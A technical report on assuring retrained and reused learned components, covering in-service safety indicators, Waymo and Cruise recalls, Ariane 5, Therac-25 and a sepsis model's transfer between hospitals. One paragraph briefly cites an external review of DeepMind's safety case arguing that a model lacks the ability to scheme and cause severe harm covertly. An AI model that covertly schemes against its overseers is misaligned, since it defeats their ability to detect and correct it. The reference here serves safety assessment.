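The maker could also prove directly that the two versions behave alike. *Revisiting Differential Verification* studies this for pruned and retrained networks, and examines which forms of equivalence software can prove efficiently. Such a proof could show that the new detector agrees with the old one on every slightly altered version of an old test image, which would support keeping the old results for those images. But a detector that agrees with the old one also repeats its mistakes, so the maker would want agreement only in situations that the retraining was not supposed to change.

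## How wrong or missing rules are found and corrected in service

Tests, proofs and comparisons between versions can show that a retrained component still meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are right. If nobody wrote a requirement for some situation, every version can pass its tests and still be dangerous there. Complete reassessment, transfer assurance, change plans and safety shields all start from a list of requirements, so they depend on someone noticing when the list is wrong.

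### From a near miss to a new rule

The factory vehicle's rule to brake for people within 2 m has a gap of this kind, because it doesn't cover when the vehicle may move again. Suppose the vehicle stops for a worker, who then crouches in front of it to pick up a bolt. The detector is poor at recognising crouching people and no longer reports anyone, so the vehicle drives on and the worker has to jump aside.

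The maker might learn of this from the worker, or from logs that show a stop, a restart and another stop within a few seconds. Engineers study the recordings and find that the detector stops detecting people who crouch, and that no requirement covers restarting. Retraining the detector with images of crouching people would address only the first problem, and the vehicle would still drive at the next person it stopped detecting for some other reason. So the engineers add a requirement that the vehicle, after stopping for a person, stays still until a worker releases it. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce this, and the maker may retrain the detector as well.

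The maker next runs regression tests to check that the change hasn't broken something that used to work, for instance by replaying old recordings and looking for negative flips. It also has to look for new hazards, since a vehicle that waits for a worker could block an emergency exit. The maker then releases the change and checks that the dangerous restarts have stopped.

This last check is easy to end too early. Suppose the vehicle used to restart dangerously after 1 in 500 stops. At 10 stops a day, it makes only 70 stops a week, so even without the fix it would have an 87% chance of going a week without a dangerous restart. To be 95% confident that the rate has fallen, the maker needs about 1,500 stops without a dangerous restart. That takes one vehicle 150 days, or a fleet of 20 about a week.

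Few published systems connect all these steps. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for running learned components responsibly. Many of the tools detect a change in the data, record where a model came from or block a release, but they rarely link a signal from service to the model's history and to a person responsible for acting on it. Most of the studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them over a long period in a real organisation.

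### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless cars, standardizes the search for signals through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement taken in service that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains that each SPI has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is violated. Ordinary performance figures, such as deliveries per hour, are not linked to the safety case in this way.

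UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm or failures that have already happened, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning. Accidents and interventions by human drivers are lagging indicators, while the number of low-confidence classifications is a leading one. In the factory, the maker could count both collisions with people and disagreements between the laser scanner and the camera's detector. Collisions are unambiguous but rare. If the detector's miss rate doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the vehicle would fail to detect someone every 50 days instead of every 100, and most of those people would step aside. Comparing the scanner with the detector could reveal the change much sooner, although cardboard boxes would cause many of the alarms.

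Makers can choose indicators by asking how each claim could be false. Herd and Heinemann describe a method by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy that does this systematically and links each possible challenge to something a monitor can measure. They also mention work by Ratiu and others on "meta-SPIs", which check whether the indicators are adequate.

Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case, so indicators miss whatever the safety case overlooks. The monitors that transfer assurance derives from assumptions have the same limitation. The factory's safety case made no claim about restarting, so no indicator would have covered restarts. A maker therefore also needs broad signals that don't depend on a particular claim, such as a record of every hard stop and an easy way for workers to report a scare.

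### Updating confidence during operation

An indicator that is simply met or violated gives a manager little guidance on how much a claim has weakened. Herd and Heinemann use subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs, to keep a running score. Confidence in a claim consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty because of a lack of evidence. If *r* observations support the claim and *s* contradict it, then:

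*belief = r / (r + s + W)*

*disbelief = s / (r + s + W)*

*uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)*

*W* is usually 2, so with no observations the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Herd and Heinemann use the example of a detector for traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Belief in the claim that it performs well enough is therefore 2,334 / 2,442 ≈ 0.956, disbelief is 0.043 and uncertainty is 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may not be good enough to justify such a firm opinion.

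During operation, the monitor checks images in groups of 10. An image counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If 2 of the 10 images are violations, the belief for that group is 8 / 12 ≈ 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty are each 2 / 12 ≈ 0.17.

The software combines this result with the earlier opinion in two steps. It first pools the evidence, which hardly changes the belief here, because 2,342 observations in favour and 108 against still give 0.955. It then moves part of the belief to disbelief as a penalty, in proportion to the violations. Herd and Heinemann take this operation from their earlier work. If, for illustration, the share moved equals the group's disbelief of one sixth, belief falls from 0.955 to 0.80 and disbelief rises to 0.20. It would then take about 870 groups without a violation to restore the old belief, or fewer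 when the added uncertainty is included.

Herd and Heinemann chose this asymmetry because a period without violations is weak evidence that builds up slowly, while a violation may require action at once. As a result, the score works more like an alarm whose sensitivity someone has to set, and it is no longer the probability that the claim is true.

The example also shows that the alarm could easily be too sensitive. If only one cone is in range, missing it counts as missing every cone in the image. A detector that finds 95.66% of cones, as in the tests, would fail in 4.34% of such images. If the misses were independent, about 36% of groups would contain at least one violation, and belief would keep falling even though the detector was no worse than before. The calculation also gives equal weight to cones counted in the tests and images counted by the monitor, although these are different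 units.

Herd and Heinemann evaluated the method only in a driving simulator. In a scene where some cones hid others, belief in the claim fell after violations and recovered slowly. In a scene without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. Considerable uncertainty remained in a short night-time scene. These results show that the score behaves as designed, but not that it warns of real danger in time. The simulator also supplies the true number of cones, which is not available on a real road, so the monitor would need a substitute there, such as a second sensor. The method assumes that successive groups of images are independent, although they often show the same cones.

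Herd and Heinemann suggest using the score to trigger data collection, retraining or closer supervision, but only after a fall in confidence has lasted for a set period. After retraining, the maker would have to decide how much of the old score to keep.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus that displays its visual stop signals. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes driverless taxis that stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

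The cars have a function that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. It had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus it was waiting for, and moved the car. Waymo doesn't say whether it retrained a model, but retraining a predictor could have the same effect. The function was the same as before but became dangerous because its input had changed, and a test of the predictor alone might have shown an improvement.

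Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first event it knows of on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company decided not to wait for its next regular release, and between 5 and 17 November it installed a fix on all the cars in stages. With the fix, staying still for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo reports "successful validation" before the installation but doesn't describe the tests. It knows of 12 citations for such events and no collisions.

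The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also opened an investigation on 17 October. It did so in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). An incident in Atlanta prompted the Austin school district to review video from its bus cameras, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found violations going back to the first week of classes in August, none of which its drivers had reported.

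The violations continued after the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine by late January 2026. At least four of the Austin incidents happened after the November update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Atlanta's count begins in May 2025, before the August release, so that release probably wasn't the only cause.

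No change to the prediction method would have removed the cause of one later incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, the car's software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The car's initial stop was correct, so retesting its bus detector would not have revealed that one wrong answer could release the car. A possible remedy is a rule that a single human answer can't release the car while its cameras still detect a stop arm.

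Waymo also collected new data. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company met with the Austin district in December to review data on different light patterns. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* describes a four-hour test with two Waymo cars and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Two or three more violations followed. The test could help engineers record light patterns, but four hours with seven parked buses was too little testing to show that a rare error had disappeared.

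In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. These statements are compatible because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it and more people were looking for incidents, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate didn't rise. Still, the later incidents show that the fix didn't end the problem. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the first known event in 2025 didn't lead to a citation either.

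### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to pull over or stay still after a collision, depending on the type of collision. In this incident, it classified the impact as a side collision and chose to pull over. The fault could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. Pulling over makes sense after a scraped door because it clears the road, but the design had no effective safeguard for a person who might be under the car. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and the faulty software dated back two years.

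Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar situations. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have had one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Cruise halted its driverless fleet on 26 October. It also cites an earlier decision by the California authorities as a reason.

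Cruise then changed the collision software. It reports that a car with the update would have stayed still in the October accident, and that it installed the update on test cars with human supervisors before any return to driverless operation. Because the driverless fleet was halted, the fault could not recur in driverless service and the fix could not be tested there.

Driving the test cars could not have proved that the fix worked either. Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without a recurrence to show with 95% confidence that the fault now occurred less than once in 10 million miles. The evidence for such a fix has to come from simulations and staged collisions with dummies. These tests should cover people in many positions, not just replay the original accident. Waymo could more easily check its fix on the road because its cars pass thousands of school buses a week.

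In both cases, the car stopped and then moved when it should have stayed still. A requirement that covers only braking, like the factory vehicle's, would not have prevented either event.

### When to reopen the safety case

A maker can correct one fault without checking whether the rest of the safety case is still sound. To prevent this, the maker can decide in advance which events will reopen the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case state how long it remains valid and why, and what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

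The six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its AI models lacks certain abilities it would need to cause severe harm covertly. They point out that the company is working to improve some of the underlying abilities because these make its products more useful. The safety case therefore depends on a condition that the developer is trying to change. A vehicle maker is in a similar position if its safety case assumes a low speed while its sales staff promise faster deliveries.

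The reviewers also ask for a precise description of the system, including the tools it can use, and of who uses it and for what. They want this mainly to judge the scope of the argument, but a maker can also reopen the safety case whenever something departs from the description. For the factory vehicle, the maker might set the safety case to expire after a year and reopen it earlier if the vehicle touches anyone or carries a heavier load, or if people in unfamiliar clothing enter the hall.

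Makers should also decide how many events justify a correction. If a safety case includes the claim that a car always stays stopped for a school bus, one violation disproves it. If the claim is only that violations are rarer than among human drivers, engineers have to collect enough events to estimate a rate. Waymo decided to install a fix 38 days after the first known event.

### Learning in service and the risk to the public

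Supporters of learning in service argue that some hazards are too rare or strange for anyone to foresee. The Cruise accident supports their argument, because a test team might never have thought of what happened. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian in front of the car, and the pedestrian then lay where the car's sensors misjudged the impact.

The school bus case supports them less, because the duty to stop is written into traffic law and Waymo could have tested every release against it. Some of Waymo's later recalls also support them less, because floods and roadworks are foreseeable, even if their details aren't. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns driving at speed in motorway construction zones.

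The Austin school district objects that its pupils bear the risk while Waymo learns. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district describes a Waymo car that drove past a stopped bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of the car, while the pupil was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school bus hours, and Waymo refused.

Waymo answers that none of these incidents led to a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. If this is right, removing the cars could increase the danger, because passengers would travel with human drivers instead. According to Waymo, human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 such violations a year before the school district reduced the number. But comparing a total for all the drivers in a city with about two dozen violations by one small fleet requires knowing how many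 stopped buses each group met. Waymo considered human violation rates before the recall but gives no figures in its report. Even if its cars do better on average, that doesn't settle whether the company should have kept driving at those hours with a known fault that a temporary restriction could have made harmless.

Makers can still learn from service while reducing the public's exposure by using shadow running, in which a new version processes live sensor data while the old version drives, and engineers study the differences. This might have revealed the August fault before it made any car move, because the old version would have stayed still beside a stopped school bus while the new one calculated that it should go. However, the new version's decisions have no effect in shadow running, so engineers can't observe what would have happened next. Mistakes that both versions make also don't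 show up as differences. Finally, the conditions that trigger a fault have to occur during the trial, and cars in a July trial would have encountered few school buses.

In a staged release, the maker installs the new version on a few vehicles first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad update. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case mentions a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

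Staged releases are best at catching faults that appear quickly and often. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week across the whole fleet. If the company had put the August release on 5% of its cars for one week, the chance of a citation would have been about 8%. Internal monitoring records events that the police don't, so the chance of noticing the fault would have been higher. Still, the August release seems to have gone out gradually. Waymo dates the broad deployment to mid-September, and the first event it knows of came after that.

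A maker can learn more from a small first stage by sending the vehicles, with a human supervisor on board, to places where difficult situations occur. In the school bus case, this would have meant driving repeatedly past school bus stops in the morning and afternoon, with the supervisor ready to brake if the car began to move too soon.

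## What reuse has saved and where it has failed

A company that enters a new city, hospital or industry usually expects its earlier safety work to reduce the safety work needed there. European research projects have set targets for this saving since 2011 but have published few measurements of it. Failures of reuse are better documented because official inquiries and outside researchers have examined several in detail.

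### Many targets and one calculated saving

Three European efforts, OPENCOSS, SafeCer and AMASS, developed methods and tools for reusing certification evidence. Simula's *OPENCOSS* lists percentages that the project hoped to demonstrate, rather than results. De la Vara, Parra and colleagues do the same in *AMASS*, as does ARTEMIS, the research programme behind SafeCer's second phase (nSafeCer).

| Project | Figure | What it refers to | Status |
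|---|---|---|---|
| OPENCOSS, 2011–2015 | 40% | Recurring certification costs when a component moves to another system | Target |
| OPENCOSS | 30% | The same costs when it moves to another industry | Target |
| nSafeCer, from 2012 | 15% | Effort and time for recertification | Target |
| nSafeCer | Up to 85% | Work on developing components | Estimate |
| AMASS, 2016–2019 | 50% | Effort for assurance and certification | Target |
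| AMASS | 40% | Cost of recertifying a product | Target |

The 85% figure comes from a 1995 paper on software reuse. ARTEMIS adds two shares of a system's components, the 20% that are generic and the 65% whose functions recur in many systems. A company would save 85% if it could reuse all of these components at no cost. That saving applies only to developing components, so the company would still have to analyse the new system's hazards and test the assembled product.

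AMASS tried its tools in 11 industrial case studies, from satellite software to train control. De la Vara, Parra and colleagues write that the case studies demonstrated the project's goals to varying degrees, but they give no percentages. CORDIS's *Architecture-driven, Multi-concern and Seamless Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems* mentions a benchmarking process that quantified the results, but it gives no numbers either. Any measured savings should be in a separate benchmarking report, which CORDIS describes as a comparison with earlier practice.

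De la Vara (2020) asked the engineers, managers and assessors in the case studies what benefits and shortcomings they had found, so the results are opinions rather than measurements of hours or costs. The participants named 31 different benefits, but only two concerned reuse, and each was reported in only one case study. This surprised de la Vara, who suggests that the support for reuse may be either too basic or too far ahead of current practice. Infineon had tried to reuse safety documents within a product family, and Honeywell had tried to reuse automotive ones for aircraft. Both case studies produced requests for better support in reassessing a system, and much of the saving would have to come from reassessment.

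Gallina, the project's technical manager, adds that researchers had only partly demonstrated the tools' efficiency for recertification in the space industry and had never evaluated it for products that cross into another jurisdiction.

The most specific figures come from a computing platform that Thales wanted to move from trains to aircraft. *An Industrial Experience in Cross Domain Assurance Projects* (Ruiz, Larrucea and colleagues, 2015) compared the railway software standard EN 50128 with its aviation counterpart, DO-178C. About 28% of the items had a full equivalent in the other standard, 53% had a partial one and 19% had none. Evidence for the fully equivalent items could be used in both industries, but the engineers had to identify what was missing for the rest.

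Ruiz and colleagues estimate the saving in effort at about 27% "based on our experience" and at 54.4% with their own method. They derived these numbers from measures of reuse, such as how many aviation requirements the railway evidence could satisfy. They did not time a team that reused the evidence against one that started afresh. It is also unclear whether the 54.4% applies to the total assurance effort or only to the 41.5% of it that they estimate their method can affect. If it applies only to that part, the total saving would be 0.415 × 0.544, or about 23%.

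All five authors worked for Thales, which wanted to reuse the platform, or for Tecnalia, which developed the method. The platform was also a favourable case because it was a computer and operating system that did not have to recognise anything in its surroundings. Moving it from train to aircraft therefore changed its task less than it would have changed a pedestrian detector's. *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains* (Ruiz, Juez and colleagues, 2017) later reported that practitioners had validated the approach and that it can reduce certification costs.

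Projects on learned components, including SAFEXPLAIN and the work of Fraunhofer IESE, add no measured saving to this.

### How the saving can disappear

Safety work on a reused part can cost more than the reuse saves. Fenn (2013) describes this in *Transferable Safety*, drawing on experience at the defence company BAE Systems, which buys existing equipment such as radios and navigation units for military aircraft. Much of this equipment comes with evidence produced for civil aviation. British authorities have also refused to accept the American certification of some aircraft as it stood.

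Under both the British military standard and the civil rules, engineers identify how the equipment could cause harm, rate the severity, look for ways to reduce the likelihood and decide how much assurance those measures need. But the military standard lets engineers take into account that a hazard may seldom lead to an accident, while the civil rules allow a lower level of assurance only if an independent system provides protection. The civil rules also apply the required level to the whole unit, whereas the military standard applies it to the functions that reduce the risk. Sound evidence produced for one set of rules can therefore fail to show what the other requires.

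Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more general objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety emerges from how a system's parts interact with each other, with people and with their surroundings. A part can meet its specification and still contribute to an accident. Evidence about the part is still useful, but engineers have to judge again whether it is good enough for the new setting.

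Fenn sees the main pitfall as undeclared context, the facts designers leave out because they seemed too obvious to mention on the original project. Examples include a different compiler, a faster processor and a change in the order in which programs run. Each can undermine old test results even if the software's job has not changed. Asking designers to write down everything would not solve the problem, because the important assumptions could get lost among trivial ones.

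### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's position and motion, used practically the same design and software as those of Ariane 4. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reconstructed the failure in *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996):

1. Part of the software aligned the units before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it continued to run for about 40 seconds of flight.
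2. This part calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became much larger than before.
3. The software tried to convert the value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the program had no protection against this error.
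4. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after such an error. The active unit ran the same software and failed a fraction of a second later.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
6. The rocket turned sharply against the airflow, and the forces tore it apart.

Engineers deliberately left out the missing protection. They had found seven conversions that could fail in this way and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that physics or a large safety margin kept these values within range, which was a reasonable judgement for Ariane 4.

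The alignment function kept running after lift-off because of another Ariane 4 requirement, that the launch team be able to quickly restart a countdown interrupted late. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the developers kept the code that later failed, presumably because of the usual argument for reuse, that there is no reason to change software that has worked well.

The project partners had agreed on the assumption that the horizontal bias would stay small, and it was at least partly documented. But the source code did not mention the justification, and the board found that the volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements, so checking the units against those requirements could not have revealed the conflict.

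Jézéquel and Meyer argued in *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (1997) that a contract in the code could have prevented the accident. In the form used for reusable components, it might read:

*If the horizontal bias is between −32,768 and 32,767, the conversion gives a correct result.*

A contract stating the software's limit would have given the engineers who adapted it for Ariane 5 a condition to check against the new rocket. Ken Garlington, an aerospace software engineer, objected that the contract alone would have achieved little. Somebody still had to compare the limit with Ariane 5's trajectory, and the project had not given that trajectory to the people who would have needed it. Checking the condition in flight would have detected the overflow, but the software would still have needed a safe response.

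Garlington's objection is convincing, but the contract could still have helped if combined with a domain-change analysis. That analysis would have listed the trajectory as a difference between the rockets and traced every value that depends on velocity. With both, an engineer could have found the problem with a short calculation. A realistic test would also have found it. After the accident, engineers ran the software with Ariane 5 trajectory data and reproduced the failure.

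### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Leveson and Turner describe the causes in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment and fired it at a metal target. A turntable moved the target and a filter into the beam's path. If the strong beam was on while the turntable was in the electron position, the beam hit the patient directly.

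In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and one part of the software did not detect the correction during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam remained set for X-rays. The machine then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which gave the operator no useful information. In the first accident, the patient was prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second.

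AECL had reused software routines from the Therac-20, an earlier machine that contained the same error. A physicist at the University of Chicago discovered this after hearing about the Tyler accidents. Students there often blew fuses when they entered unusual combinations of settings on a Therac-20. The Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from coming on in a dangerous configuration, so the error was only a nuisance. AECL left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

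The Therac-20's good record showed that its software and interlocks were safe together. The unstated assumption was that it showed the software was safe on its own. AECL could have treated each blown fuse as a sign that the software had issued a dangerous command, but nobody appears to have done so.

A contract would probably not have exposed this. It would have had to state the assumption that separate hardware prevents the beam from coming on when the turntable is in the wrong position. The programmers didn't know about the error, so they had no reason to write that the software depended on such protection. Starting from the hardware would have worked better. An engineer who wanted to remove an interlock could have asked which accidents it prevented and what would prevent them once it was gone. The answer would have been the software, which would then have needed much stronger evidence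 that it was safe. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out residual software errors.

Fixing one error was also not enough. In January 1987, a different software fault caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington. AECL's later changes included an independent hardware shutdown, which could protect against errors nobody had found yet.

Makers of learned components can repeat this mistake with safety shields. Suppose a retrained controller drives for a year without an accident because a shield corrects it twice a day. If the maker moves the controller to a cheaper vehicle without the shield, the year's record is weak evidence that the new vehicle is safe.

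### A sepsis model in another hospital

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, used data from three health systems to develop a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues evaluated it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

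The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUC measured in Michigan was 0.63.

The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and sepsis occurred in 843 of these, or 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%, but it found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is 7% of all sepsis cases.

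Part of the gap arose because Epic's developers had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and clinicians' actions, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Epic also objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. The original figures were still a poor guide to the model's performance in Michigan, because a hospital that read "0.83" could not know how much that figure depended on the definition and the tuning.

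A subtler assumption was that the model's inputs would be available before doctors suspected sepsis. One input was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so a high score could reflect what the doctor already believed. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), with data from more than 77,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Once they excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness, the model did no better than chance.

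The model has also helped patients. In a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed doctors and pharmacists the model's alerts for only some patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The benefit came from the model, the threshold and how staff responded to alerts, so another hospital could not expect the same result from copying the software alone.

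Epic revised the model in 2022. The company changed the definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before use, according to the medical news site STAT. Epic now reuses the design and training procedure across hospitals, and each hospital has to produce its own evidence for the model it trains.

Experiments with other models support this approach. In *Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites* (2023), Moor, Bennett and colleagues trained models on intensive care data from several countries. The average AUC was about 0.85 at hospitals that had contributed training data and 0.76 at hospitals that had not. Fine-tuning on a small part of a new hospital's data recovered about half of this drop.

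A contract for Epic's original model could have stated how the developers defined sepsis, which patients they had studied and when each input becomes available. A hospital could have compared these with its own practice and found the first and third problems without running the model. To calculate the AUC of 0.63, it would have needed to run the model on its own patients, without showing the scores to doctors, and compare the scores with the outcomes.

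### Robotaxis in new cities

Robotaxi companies reuse far more than a single component. Waymo uses the same sensors, computer, driving software and safety procedures in every city. When it announced its next group of cities in November 2025, Waymo said it first compares the software's performance in a new city with a proven baseline to find the city's unusual features. It then refines the software where necessary and tests it on the road and in simulation. Waymo said each new city requires fewer refinements.

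The time Waymo took to enter some cities is consistent with this claim.

| City | Starting point | Driverless service for the public | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | First public trial riders, with a human driver, April 2017 | October 2020 | 3.5 years |
| Austin | First driverless trips for employees, March 2024 | March 2025 | 1 year |
| Atlanta | Service announced, September 2024 | June 2025 | 9 months |
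| Miami | Service announced, December 2024 | January 2026 | 13 months |

The times are only roughly comparable because the starting points differ. Waymo had also tested cars in Austin and Miami years earlier. Factors other than reuse could also explain the faster entry. By 2024 Waymo had better sensors and more money than in 2017, and Texas didn't require a permit for driverless service when Waymo opened in Austin. Isolating the effect of reuse would require Waymo to publish how many hours of testing and how many software changes each city needed.

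Tesla has made a stronger claim about reuse, arguing that its cars can drive almost anywhere with cameras and a general neural network, without the detailed city maps that Waymo prepares. In July 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said Tesla's ride service could probably reach half of the US population by the end of the year. At that point, Tesla was carrying passengers in the Austin and San Francisco areas, with an employee in the car. The software could drive in many more places, but Tesla wasn't yet confident enough in it to remove the employee from its regular service.

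Outsiders have rarely checked these claims. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with human crash rates and found far fewer injuries per mile for the driverless cars. The study passed peer review, but Kusano and colleagues worked for Waymo. Most of the miles came from Phoenix and San Francisco, where the cars had driven for years, so the result is weak evidence about the first months in a new city.

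A company can't gather the missing evidence quickly in a new city. If human drivers there have one serious crash every 5 million miles, the company's robotaxis would need to drive about 15 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. With 100 robotaxis each driving 100 miles a day, that would take 1,500 days, or just over four years. Some credit for miles driven in other cities is therefore unavoidable, and how much depends on how similar the cities are.

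The school-bus violations in Austin and Atlanta show a limit of deciding what to test by comparing cities. An engineer who listed the differences between Phoenix and Austin might have left out school buses, because drivers must stop for them in both cities. A software release contributed to the violations, so the move to new cities was not the only cause, and Austin's bus cameras may have revealed a fault that went unnoticed elsewhere. A company that tests only what is new in a city would miss such a fault. Repeating a fixed set of tests for basic legal duties in every city and after every release would have had a better chance of finding it.
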